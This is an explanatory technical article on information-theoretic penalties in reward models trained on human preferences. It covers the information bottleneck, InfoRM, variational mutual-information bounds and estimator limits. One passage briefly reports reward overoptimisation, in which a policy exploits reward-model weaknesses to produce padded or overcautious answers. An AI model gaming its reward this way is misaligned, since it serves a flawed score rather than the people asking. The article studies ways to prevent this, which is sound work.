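# Mutual-information penalties in learning reward functions from human feedback

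## What does it mean to penalise information when learning a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. At each step the system is in some state S and takes an action A. Its *policy*, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. For a language model, the state is the prompt and the action is the response. In a video game the reward is the score, but most tasks people want a machine to do have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, which is hard to reward because nobody knows how to write "good scrambled egg" as a function of the robot's sensors. The usual solution is to learn a *reward model* from human feedback. This is a function, in practice a neural network, that scores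 state-action pairs in place of a human judge.

Human data never fully determine the reward, so a reward model can learn to rely on features that merely tend to accompany approval, such as the length of a response. One proposed remedy is a mutual-information penalty, an extra term in the training objective that grows with the amount of information the model retains about its input. The hope is that the information it discards is irrelevant to the reward.

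The human feedback, Y, can be a comparison, in which a person picks the better of two clips or answers. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds to compare each pair of short clips, and about an hour of such work was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. Feedback can also be a demonstration, in which a person does the task and the learner infers a reward that would explain the behaviour. Inferring a reward this way is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), which *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su and colleagues, 2020) defines as the search for a reward from which reinforcement learning would recover the expert's policy. Finally, feedback can be an indirect reaction, such as frowning, rephrasing the question or closing the window, and the learner then has to work out both what the reaction means and what provoked it.

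### From comparisons to a trained policy

Almost all work with comparisons uses the *Bradley-Terry model*. It turns a difference in reward r into a probability of choice:

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid s) = \sigma\big(r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Chess players will recognise the Elo rating system. To fit the reward model, one minimises the average surprise at the choices people made, where $a_w$ is the response they preferred and $a_l$ the one they rejected:

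$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(s,a_w) - r(s,a_l)\big)\big]$$

Only differences enter, so adding 5 to every reward changes nothing.

The formula is a known simplification. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two of its assumptions, that preferences depend only on reward differences and that they are transitive, and notes that real preferences violate both. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) stresses cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score can represent. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, answer that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, which is easier than getting the probabilities right. That seems a fair defence of the formula, except in cycles, where no right order exists. Christiano and colleagues corrected more crudely for human error by assuming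 that the annotator answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps every predicted probability between 5% and 95%.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) uses this model in two stages, usually after some supervised training on demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose version of RLHF set the pattern for language models. In the reward-modelling stage, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and OpenAI used the loss above to train a 6-billion-parameter network to predict the rankings. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to produce responses that this network scored highly.

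Two details from that work matter for information penalties. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a fair part of Y is error or personal taste. And when the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfit in a single pass. Treating all the comparisons from one prompt as a single batch element fixed this. A network that can fit every label will also fit things unrelated to the preferences labellers share.

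*Reward overoptimisation*, or reward hacking, then follows. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, report that the learned reward and human preference typically rise together early in the second stage. Later, the policy exploits weaknesses in the reward model and increasingly gives padded or overcautious answers. Researchers can try to stop this by constraining the policy or by repairing the reward, and the information terms discussed here mostly repair the reward.

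### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. For a variable Y that takes the value y with probability p(y),

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$$

Entropy is in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known.

The *KL divergence* (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far a distribution p is from a distribution q:

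$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is zero when the two agree and large when q gives low probability to things that p makes common. *Mutual information* is then

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = D_{KL}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p(x)\,p(y)\big)$$

The first form is the drop in uncertainty about Y that comes from learning X. The second compares the world as it is with one where X and Y keep their frequencies but have nothing to do with each other. *Conditional mutual information*, which TU Berlin's *Mutual Information* writes as a difference of conditional entropies, is how much Z tells about X to someone who already knows Y:

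$$I(X;Z\mid Y) = H(X\mid Y) - H(X\mid Z,Y)$$

For example, suppose the prompt S is "Is 7 prime?" or "Is 8 prime?", the response A is "yes" or "no", and all four pairs are equally likely. A correct answer earns reward 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Before we see the pair, the reward R is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so we have 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The pair determines R exactly, so seeing it removes that uncertainty, and I((S,A);R) = 1 bit.

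Now let an annotator record the reward and flip it by mistake 10% of the time, and call the record Y. Seeing the pair now moves the forecast of Y only from 50–50 to 90–10. The leftover uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, and 0.531 bits remain. One error in ten has destroyed almost half the information. (The KL divergence of 90–10 from 50–50 is also 0.531 bits. Swap the two distributions and it is 0.737, so the order matters.)

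### The information bottleneck

Which part of an input should a learner keep? Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, answered that one needs a second variable to say what is relevant. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave of the same speech, and if the words are what matter then nothing is lost by keeping only the transcript. In general, compute a representation Z from the input X, and choose it to minimise

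$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

At β = 0, Z collapses to a single point. Z becomes more detailed as β grows, but it can never contain more information about Y than X does. This limit is called the data-processing inequality, and *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), a review of the field, attributes the trade-off to it.

Miao and colleagues' reward model, InfoRM, has a bottleneck of this kind between the text and the score. Their objective, which training maximises, is

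$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z\mid Y)$$

Here β multiplies the information that the learner should lose, whereas in Tishby and colleagues' formula it multiplies the information to keep, so a large β means heavy compression in InfoRM and light compression in Tishby's formula. From here on, β is the weight on the information penalty, as in InfoRM. The two objectives are otherwise equivalent. Since Z depends only on X, the chain rule for mutual information gives I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y), and InfoRM's objective becomes (1+β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z). A weight of 0.1 in this form corresponds to a weight of 11 in Tishby's. Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real text, so training uses variational bounds, which are computable and lie on a known side of the true value.

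We can see what the objective does by comparing three things that Z might store in the prime-number example, where X is the prompt-response pair and Y is the annotator's noisy record. All figures are in bits.

| What Z stores | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | I(X;Z∣Y) | Objective at β = 0.1 | Objective at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole pair | 2 | 0.531 | 1.469 | 0.384 | −2.407 |
| Only whether the answer is correct | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 | 0.484 | −0.407 |
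| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Storing the whole pair predicts the label no better than storing only the correctness of its responses, so without a penalty the two are equally good. A light penalty makes storing only correctness the better choice. If the penalty is heavy, the best representation stores nothing, and the reward model gives every response the same score.

The example is an easy case for the penalty because the label does not depend on which question the user asked. But if annotators prefer long answers, length does carry information about Y, and nothing in the objective specifically removes it.

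### Three latent variables, two signs

Papers in this area use "latent reward" to mean at least three different things, and a formula that makes sense for one can be nonsense for another.

The simplest latent variable is the hidden reward R, the score that a person has in mind but never states. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) uses the phrase "latent human reward function" in this sense, and Christiano and colleagues likewise treat the reward as a latent factor that explains the human's judgements. A second kind is the representation Z, a list of numbers inside the reward model from which a last layer computes the score. InfoRM's latent variable is of this kind; it is part of the network and doesn't correspond to anything in a person's mind. A third is the context m, which selects one reward function out of several, such as which task a demonstrator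 was doing or whether a user likes short or long answers.

The information term has a different sign in different methods, as the table shows for objectives that training maximises.

| Latent variable | Information term | Sign | What the term guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation Z, computed from the input | −β I(X;Z∣Y) | Penalty | Z stores details that do not help to predict the feedback |
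| Hidden reward R, decoded from reactions | +β I((S,A);R) | Bonus | R follows noise in the reactions, such as a user's mood, and not what the system did |
| Context m, inferred from behaviour | +β I((S,A);m) | Bonus | The model ignores m and learns one averaged reward for everybody |

These aims are compatible because they address different risks. A representation computed from the full text has access to everything in it, so the risk is keeping too much. A reward decoded from a stranger's frown, or a context variable that the rest of the network may not use, may carry no information about the state-action pair. In the prime-number example, the useful amount is 1 bit. A learner that stores the whole pair keeps one bit too many, while one whose R tracks only the user's mood is missing the useful bit.

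### Similar terms that do something else

The *KL penalty to the reference policy* is the term most readers will have met already. In the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF the policy usually maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)\big] - \eta\, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot\mid s)\big)$$

where the *reference policy* $\pi_{ref}$ is the model as it stood before this stage. (Many papers write β for η.) InstructGPT's developers added it to reduce overoptimisation. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the mechanism: it keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained, where its scores are more likely to be right. It does nothing to the reward model, so a score that favours padding goes on favouring it, and the policy just cannot move far enough to take full advantage. Miao and colleagues object that the constraint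 also blocks good changes, because it acts on the probability of each token. One can use both remedies at once, and they tested InfoRM with the KL penalty and without. What makes the two easy to confuse is that the usual bound on a bottleneck penalty is also a KL divergence, but one between the distribution of Z and a fixed Gaussian. No policy appears in it.

The *entropy bonus* in maximum-entropy methods rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied. Jeon and colleagues recall that in IRL, without such a regulariser, a constant reward explains any expert, since every behaviour is then optimal. With the bonus, the only optimal policy under a constant reward is to act uniformly at random, so an expert who acts otherwise is evidence against that reward. The bonus applies to the learner's policy and does not limit what a latent reward variable may contain. It is also related to the KL penalty.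 Leibfried and Grau-Moya (2019) point out in *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* that, for a fixed number of actions, maximising entropy is the same as minimising the KL divergence from a uniform policy.

Their own method uses an actual mutual-information penalty, though on the policy. Instead of a uniform reference, it uses the best reference ρ(a) that ignores the state. This is the policy's own average over states, and with it the expected KL divergence becomes I(S;A), the mutual information between state and action. The agent then maximises reward subject to I(S;A) ≤ C, which forces it to disregard distinctions between states that make little difference to its reward. For a given estimate of future value, the solution alternates between averaging the policy over states to get ρ and making each action's probability proportional to ρ(a)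 times an exponential of its value. In simulated robotics, the algorithm was competitive with the methods of its day, and on one task, Ant, it beat soft actor-critic, the leading method with a fixed uniform reference.

I(S;A) and I((S,A);R) have similar notation but can move in opposite directions. In the earlier example with two questions about primes, a policy that answers at random has I(S;A) = 0, but its rewards vary with the question-answer pair, so I((S,A);R) = 1 bit. A policy that always answers correctly has I(S;A) = 1 bit, and because its reward is always 1, I((S,A);R) = 0. A penalty on I(S;A) therefore counts against the correct policy, and a bonus on I((S,A);R) depends heavily on which policy generated the data.

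Researchers also use mutual information to choose which questions to ask annotators, favouring those whose answers should reveal most about the reward. This use guides data collection and is not a form of regularisation.

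## How can mutual information be estimated well enough to train on?

The prime-number example had only four prompt-response pairs, so finding the information was a matter of arithmetic. A real reward model reads whole conversations and turns each one into a representation Z made of many numbers. The quantity to penalise is then

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(z\mid x)}{p(z)}\right], \qquad p(z) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[p(z\mid x')\big]$$

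The numerator is easy to compute because it is the *encoder*, the part of the network that maps the input to Z, and its designer chose its form. The denominator averages the encoder over every input that could occur, which nobody can compute for real text. For other pairs of variables, such as an answer and the frown it provoked, the numerator is also unknown and only samples are available.

Estimating the probabilities from samples takes too many samples when the variables have many dimensions. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) argues that the number of samples must be much larger than (A/a)^K, where A is the range of each coordinate, a is the size of the finest detail in the density, and K is the total number of coordinates in the two variables. With ten distinguishable levels in each of 20 coordinates, (A/a)^K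 is 10²⁰. Traditional methods often fail beyond about ten dimensions. Training methods therefore replace the unknown distribution with a fixed or learned one and compute a bound on the mutual information instead of its exact value.

### The upper bound behind most penalties

Replace the unknown p(z) with a fixed distribution p₀(z), called the *prior*, and take the average KL divergence from the encoder to it. Multiplying and dividing by p(z) inside the logarithm splits this average in two:

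$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\Big] = I(X;Z) + D_{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)$$

The last term is never negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the information. It exceeds the information by the distance from the true distribution of Z to the prior. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) traces the bound to work by Barber and Agakov in 2003 and notes that it requires a known encoder density, which a reward model with a bottleneck has. The bound also applies to InfoRM's conditional penalty, because by the chain rule that penalty is never larger than I(X;Z).

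To make the left side easy to calculate, designers usually choose Gaussians. In the set-up that Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, used for imitation and IRL, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate of Z, and the prior is a standard normal. The KL divergence for one input is then

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\big(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\big)$$

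The penalty can be computed without sampling Z, but the rest of the loss cannot, because the last layers predict the feedback from a random draw of z. Ordinary backpropagation cannot compute how that draw would have changed if μ had been slightly larger. The *reparameterisation trick*, which comes from variational autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and reconstruct data), moves the randomness outside the network by drawing ε from a standard normal distribution and setting z = μ(x) + σ(x)ε. Once ε is fixed, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, with derivatives 1 and ε, so backpropagation works as usual.

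The bound can be loose enough to exceed the entropy of X. Suppose there are two equally likely inputs and Z is one-dimensional. The encoder gives Z a mean of +1 for the first input and −1 for the second, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Each KL divergence, and so the bound, is ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 − ln 0.25) = 0.818 nats. The entropy of X, which is the most Z could reveal about it, is only ln 2 = 0.693 nats. The true mutual information, computed by numerical integration, is 0.633 nats. The bound is 0.185 nats higher because of the mismatch between the prior, which has one peak, and p(z), which has two. The best-fitting Gaussian prior would only lower the bound to 0.805 nats.

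Now double the means and the standard deviation together. Someone who sees Z can tell the inputs apart exactly as well as before, so the information is still 0.633 nats, but the bound has jumped to 2. A KL reading from a training run is therefore not a measurement of information, and the penalty also pulls on the scale and shape of Z. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, complain of this high bias. As a penalty the bound is still sound, since anything that holds the total down holds the information down too. (When Peng and colleagues adjust β to meet an information budget I_c, it is this KL that they compare with the budget, so the true information may be well under it.)

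### Lower bounds for bonuses

A bonus asks that one variable should be recoverable from another, so the natural approach is to train a network to recover it. For a context m and a learned posterior q(m|s,a),

$$I((S,A);m) = H(m) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(m\mid s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(m\mid s,a)\,\|\,q(m\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The last term is never negative, so dropping it leaves the *Barber-Agakov* lower bound. If the designer draws m from a fixed distribution, H(m) is constant, and maximising the bound means maximising the log-probability that the network gives to the right context.

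The same bound handles I(Z;Y), the term that the bottleneck keeps. There q(y|z) is the reward model's forecast of the person's choice. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, point out that the expected log-probability is then the Bradley-Terry loss with its sign reversed, so ordinary reward modelling already maximises a lower bound on information. Joining the two bounds gives a loss that standard software can minimise:

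$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y\mid z)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_0(z)\big)\Big]$$

A learned posterior works well when the thing to recover is a yes-or-no preference or one of five tasks. It is much harder to write down a good distribution over whole videos or documents. One can then train a *critic* T(x,z), a network that gives a high score to pairs that belong together. To get a bound from it, multiply p(x)p(z) by e^T and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. The KL divergence from the true joint distribution to this new one cannot be negative, and rearranging that fact gives the *Donsker-Varadhan* bound:

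$$I(X;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

The first average runs over real pairs and the second over shuffled ones. The two sides are equal when T is the logarithm of p(x,z)/p(x)p(z), give or take a constant. The Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, maximises the right side with a neural network as T. There is a catch, as Poole and colleagues explain. The logarithm of an average over one batch is not, on average, the logarithm of the true average, so the numbers MINE produces are neither upper nor lower bounds. The bound of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (NWJ) avoids the outer logarithm by using log u ≤ u/e:

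$$I(X;Z) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}[T] - \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\big[e^{T-1}\big]$$

Batch averages now estimate the bound without bias, though they can still be very noisy. InfoNCE, another critic-based bound, is steadier. It scores each true pair against the other possible partners in a batch of K, but its estimate can never exceed log K, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128. Its critic also learns the density ratio only up to a multiplicative constant. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out that one therefore cannot simply plug that critic into the formula for mutual information.

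### What goes wrong when the bounds are swapped

An optimiser can change a bound on mutual information by changing the information itself or the gap between the information and the bound, whichever is easier. Suppose the penalty is a lower bound, and the encoder and critic are both trained to reduce the loss. The critic can then remove the penalty by outputting zero for every pair, which makes the Donsker-Varadhan bound zero and leaves the encoder free to store everything.

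The opposite mistake is to use the KL to the prior as a bonus. An encoder that gives every input a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 1 conveys nothing about X, yet its KL to a standard normal prior is 5,000 nats. Training would increase the bonus by pushing Z away from the prior.

One can still penalise information through a lower bound if the critic is trained to raise the bound while the encoder is trained to lower it. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) does this for one of its terms, and a second critic for the bonus gives the problem three nested levels. How well the penalty limits the information then depends on the critic, which has to stay accurate as the encoder changes.

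### CLUB, an upper bound from samples

The KL to a prior needs a known encoder, which is no help when a designer wants to break the link between two quantities whose relation nobody chose. Cheng and colleagues developed the *contrastive log-ratio upper bound* (CLUB) to fill this gap. For any two variables U and V,

$$I(U;V) \le \mathbb{E}_{p(u,v)}\big[\log p(v\mid u)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p(u)p(v)}\big[\log p(v\mid u)\big]$$

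The right side is how much better u predicts its own v than a v drawn at random from the data. The two sides differ by the KL divergence from p(u)p(v) to p(u,v), which reverses the arguments of the divergence that defines mutual information. They are equal only when U and V are independent.

In most applications p(v|u) is also unknown, so a learned q(v|u) has to replace it. Cheng and colleagues prove that the formula is still an upper bound if the joint distribution implied by q is at least as close, in KL divergence, to the true joint distribution as to the product of the marginals. If this condition fails, the error is smaller than ε if q is within ε of the true conditional.

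For the annotator who errs 10% of the time, let U be whether the answer is correct and V the annotator's record. The true mutual information is then 0.531 bits. The table gives the two bounds, in bits, for different forecasts q.

| Probability that q gives to a correct record | Learned posterior (lower bound) | CLUB with q |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.205 | 0.234 |
| 90% (the truth) | 0.531 | 1.268 |
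| 99% | 0.323 | 2.652 |

The estimate from a learned posterior can be too low but never too high. For a yes-or-no record, CLUB with the true conditional gives more than twice the true mutual information, and more than the one bit the record can hold. With an underconfident q, CLUB falls below the true value and is no longer an upper bound. An underfitted q is a risk for a penalty because the encoder can keep features that q has not yet learned to detect. Li and colleagues, who use CLUB to remove known biases from a reward model, call it an upper bound even with a learned q, without stating the condition that q must be accurate enough. Their algorithm retrains q within every batch, which makes that condition more likely to hold.

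### Other divergences

Other divergences can replace KL in the definition of mutual information. Hu and colleagues allow any *f-divergence*,

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[f\left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)\right]$$

where f is convex, f(1) = 0, P is the joint distribution and Q the product of the two separate ones. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives back ordinary mutual information. Choosing f(u) = (u−1)² gives the Pearson χ² version, which for the noisy annotator comes to 0.64.

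A critic T can bound any of these from below by E_P[T] − E_Q[f\*(T)], where f\*(t) is the largest value of tu − f(u) over u ≥ 0. For the KL divergence, f\*(t) is e^(t−1), which gives the NWJ bound again. For χ², it is t + t²/4 (when t is at least −2), so a square replaces the exponential. That should make estimates from individual batches less erratic, but a χ² penalty is far harsher on strong dependence. If V is a perfect copy of U and U has M equally likely values, ordinary mutual information is ln M, while the χ² version is M − 1. The chain rule also fails for the χ² version, so the step that turned InfoRM's conditional penalty into I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y) no longer works.

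### How far to trust the numbers

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any procedure that takes N samples and returns a number below the true information 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. For N of at least 50, such a procedure will return at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. The limit follows from a version of the birthday problem. If the rare items in a sample never repeat, the data fit a pool of roughly N² such items as well as they fit an infinite one, and the entropy of the smaller pool is only about 2 ln N. Certifying 200 bits would therefore take about 10²⁹ samples. They also found an error in the proof that MINE needs only a polynomial number of samples.

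The theorem is only a limited problem for reward learning, because a binary preference carries at most 1 bit, far below the ceiling. It also concerns lower bounds, so it does not affect the KL-to-prior penalty, which is an upper bound. It does rule out claiming, without further assumptions, that a representation keeps at least several hundred bits about its input.

Noise is the more practical problem. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) shows that even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate from n shuffled pairs is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats. With 128 pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.07 when the true value is 0.5 nats, and at least 13 when it is 10. The variance is so high because rare pairs with enormous ratios dominate the average. The paper's estimator, SMILE,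 clips those ratios, which lowers the variance but adds bias.

Song and Ermon also ran consistency tests on images. An estimator should return zero for independent variables, should not give a higher value after the data are processed, and should double its value for two independent copies of the data. None of the estimators they examined passed every test. Estimators that use a critic did badly when the mutual information was high, and those that model the densities did badly when it was low. They remark that an estimate that is off by a constant factor can still be useful for maximising or minimising mutual information. This probably explains why crude estimates often work in training, but it doesn't apply when the error changes as the encoder learns.

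Work since 2025 has made it clearer when estimation succeeds. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the dimension of the structure the two variables share matters more than the size of the data. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables linked through ten hidden dimensions and recovered the true 4 bits from 256 samples. When the link ran through all 500 dimensions, about 100,000 samples were not enough. Their procedure estimates the mutual information on subsets of different sizes, extrapolates to infinite data, and reports failure if the trend is not close to a straight line. On noisy pictures of digits, it gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, against a true value of about 3.3. At 8 bits, InfoNCE hit its ceiling and SMILE overshot, but a version of SMILE with a KL-to-Gaussian penalty on the critic's embeddings was accurate.

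Human preferences may well have a simple shared structure of this kind, but these tests used synthetic data and images. The procedure also requires training a critic many times on one fixed dataset, but a reward model's representation changes at every training step. The procedure therefore looks better suited to auditing a finished model than to computing a penalty during training.

Other researchers have tried to avoid the problems critics have when information is high. *FMMI* (2025) learns a continuous transformation between the joint and independent distributions, whereas a critic only learns to tell them apart. It reports precise estimates in high dimensions and across a wide range of true values. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, found that no estimator was best in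 every case. Estimators built on diffusion models worked best when information was high, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate. Critics could not reach high values, but in one-dimensional tests with low information they stayed accurate with as few as 500 samples. They also handled the embeddings of a trained image network well, whereas the diffusion models had to learn everything about each embedding, including the parts the two variables did not share. These results favour critics, which need less data, for a bonus of a bit or two on a reward or a context.

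## What does an information penalty do to a reward model trained on human preferences?

InfoRM is the most thoroughly tested attempt to put a bottleneck inside a preference-trained reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *InfoRM* (2024), and Miao and colleagues tried it on more language models and test sets in their 2025 extension. Its loss, described in the previous section, is a prediction term for the human choice plus β times a KL divergence to a fixed Gaussian.

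### From a response to a score

The backbone is a language model that has already gone through supervised training. It reads a prompt and one response and produces a long vector of internal activations. A linear layer turns that vector into 128 means and 128 standard deviations, which define a Gaussian distribution with 128 independent coordinates. The latent Z is a random draw from this Gaussian, and a small network, the reward head, turns Z into a single score. A standard reward model instead computes the score directly from the activations with one linear layer.

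Training encodes the preferred and the rejected response separately, with independent noise, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(g(z_w)-g(z_l)\big) + \beta\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(z\mid s,a_w)\,\|\,p_0\big) + D_{KL}\big(p(z\mid s,a_l)\,\|\,p_0\big)\Big]$$

where g is the reward head and p₀ is a standard normal distribution. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. Miao and colleagues used β = 0.1 and went through the comparisons only once, to limit overfitting.

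If a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response, its KL is zero and it carries no information. To make it informative, the encoder has to vary the mean across responses or reduce the noise, and either change adds to the penalty. Training therefore keeps a coordinate informative only if doing so lowers the preference loss by more than β times the coordinate's KL.

### From the objective to the loss

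InfoRM's stated objective is to maximise

$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\, I(X;Z\mid Y)$$

For this to make sense, X has to be the two responses in random order, and Y has to record which one won. If the winner always came first, Y would be constant, and nothing could provide information about it. With random order, Y contains exactly 1 bit. Randomizing the order doesn't change the training loss.

Conditioning the penalty on Y only changes the scale of β, even though it seems to limit the penalty to information that is irrelevant to the preference. By the chain rule, the objective equals (1+β) I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z), and dividing by 1+β gives an ordinary information bottleneck with weight β/(1+β) on I(X;Z). At β = 0.1, that weight is 0.091.

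Getting from this objective to the loss above takes several approximations. The first is to drop the conditioning and penalise I(X;Z) at the full weight β. This changes the objective by β I(Z;Y), which is at most a tenth of a bit at β = 0.1. The change would matter at β = 1, where the effective weight is one half in the exact objective and 1 in the simplified one. At a weight of 1, storing nothing is already optimal, because Z can never contain more information about Y than about X.

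The KL divergence to the standard normal then replaces I(X;Z) and overstates it. The Bradley-Terry log-probability replaces I(Z;Y), up to a constant, and understates it whenever a single score cannot express people's real choice probabilities. None of the three changes can raise the stated objective, so the trained quantity is a lower bound on it.

The remaining steps estimate the average over all comparisons from the dataset, and the average over the noise from one random draw per response. Miao and colleagues also derive the bound with one KL term per comparison, then replace that term with the sum of two, one for each response. This is harmless if Z means both latents together, because the KL divergences of independent Gaussians add.

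### How much can Z store?

A model that gives every response the same score has a preference loss of ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and incurs no information penalty. For any model with a lower total loss, the KLs for the two responses must therefore sum to less than 0.693/β, which is 6.9 nats at β = 0.1.

The ceiling is lower still for a realistic model. InfoRM picks the preferred response about 74% of the time on Anthropic's helpfulness data. With sensible confidences, a model of that accuracy cannot cut the preference loss by more than about 0.33 nats, so the combined KL is at most 3.3 nats. That is about 2.4 bits per response, roughly what a rating from one to five could carry, spread over 128 coordinates. (This follows from the published formula and is not a measurement. Code that averaged the KL over coordinates instead of summing it would allow 128 times as much.)

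Extra coordinates do not raise the ceiling, so the size of Z should matter little once it is large enough, but the published tests do not settle this. In 2024 Miao and colleagues tried 32, 64 and 128 coordinates and found 128 best, but they measured the win rate of the policy after reinforcement learning, not the accuracy of the reward model. The 2025 work considered 128 and 256 coordinates, but its sensitivity analysis varied β instead of the size of Z.

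### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar comparisons

Both papers train on Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. The held-out parts of these two datasets are the familiar test sets. In the extension, Miao and colleagues use four unfamiliar test sets: RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models; RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences and to style; the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods; and HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings. The table shows per cent accuracy for the standard reward model, then for InfoRM, with the average gain in percentage points.

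| Test set | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 64.9 → 68.7 | 68.9 → 71.2 | 70.0 → 72.1 | 77.3 → 78.5 | 2.3 |
| RM-Bench | 62.1 → 63.3 | 61.1 → 61.5 | 61.8 → 62.2 | 65.6 → 66.2 | 0.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 40.6 → 46.9 | 44.0 → 45.3 | 47.9 → 50.4 | 53.9 → 54.5 | 2.7 |
| HelpSteer | 57.6 → 60.2 | 59.8 → 62.7 | 60.3 → 61.1 | 59.7 → 62.3 | 2.2 |
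| Helpful (familiar) | 73.6 → 73.7 | 73.4 → 73.6 | 73.7 → 73.6 | 74.7 → 74.4 | 0.0 |
| Harmless (familiar) | 72.3 → 72.7 | 70.3 → 72.8 | 73.6 → 73.4 | 73.6 → 73.2 | 0.6 |

InfoRM scores higher in all sixteen comparisons on unfamiliar data, by 2.0 points on average. On familiar data, it gains 2.4 points for Llama3-8B on the harmlessness set, but the other seven differences lie between −0.4 and +0.4. As one would hope of a regulariser, the penalty removed information that did not help on the training distribution and was harmful elsewhere. The 2024 paper also found that accuracy rose from 65.4% to 66.6% on a fifth unfamiliar set, AlpacaEval.

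These numbers come without error bars, and the sixteen comparisons are not independent, since they involve only four pairs of reward models. The gains also shrink as the backbone improves. Averaged over the four unfamiliar sets, they are 3.5 points for Llama2, 1.8 for Llama3, 1.5 for Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen2.5, and the standard models' RewardBench scores rise in the same order. Replacing Llama2 with Qwen2.5 adds 12.4 points on RewardBench without a bottleneck. It is quite possible that a much larger backbone would gain very little from one, but neither paper tests a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

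The small gain on RM-Bench doesn't quite fit the idea that the penalty mainly removed features of style. RM-Bench was built to test style, so one would expect the largest improvement there.

The comparison also changes more than the penalty. InfoRM has a narrow layer, injected noise and a more flexible reward head, and any of these might improve generalisation without help from the KL term. Training the same architecture with β = 0 and comparing its accuracy would separate them. The published sensitivity tests come closest, but their smallest β is 0.001 and their outcome is again the policy's performance. (Policies trained on InfoRM did usually win more often than they lost against policies trained on the standard reward model, with GPT-4 as judge.)

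### When annotators disagree

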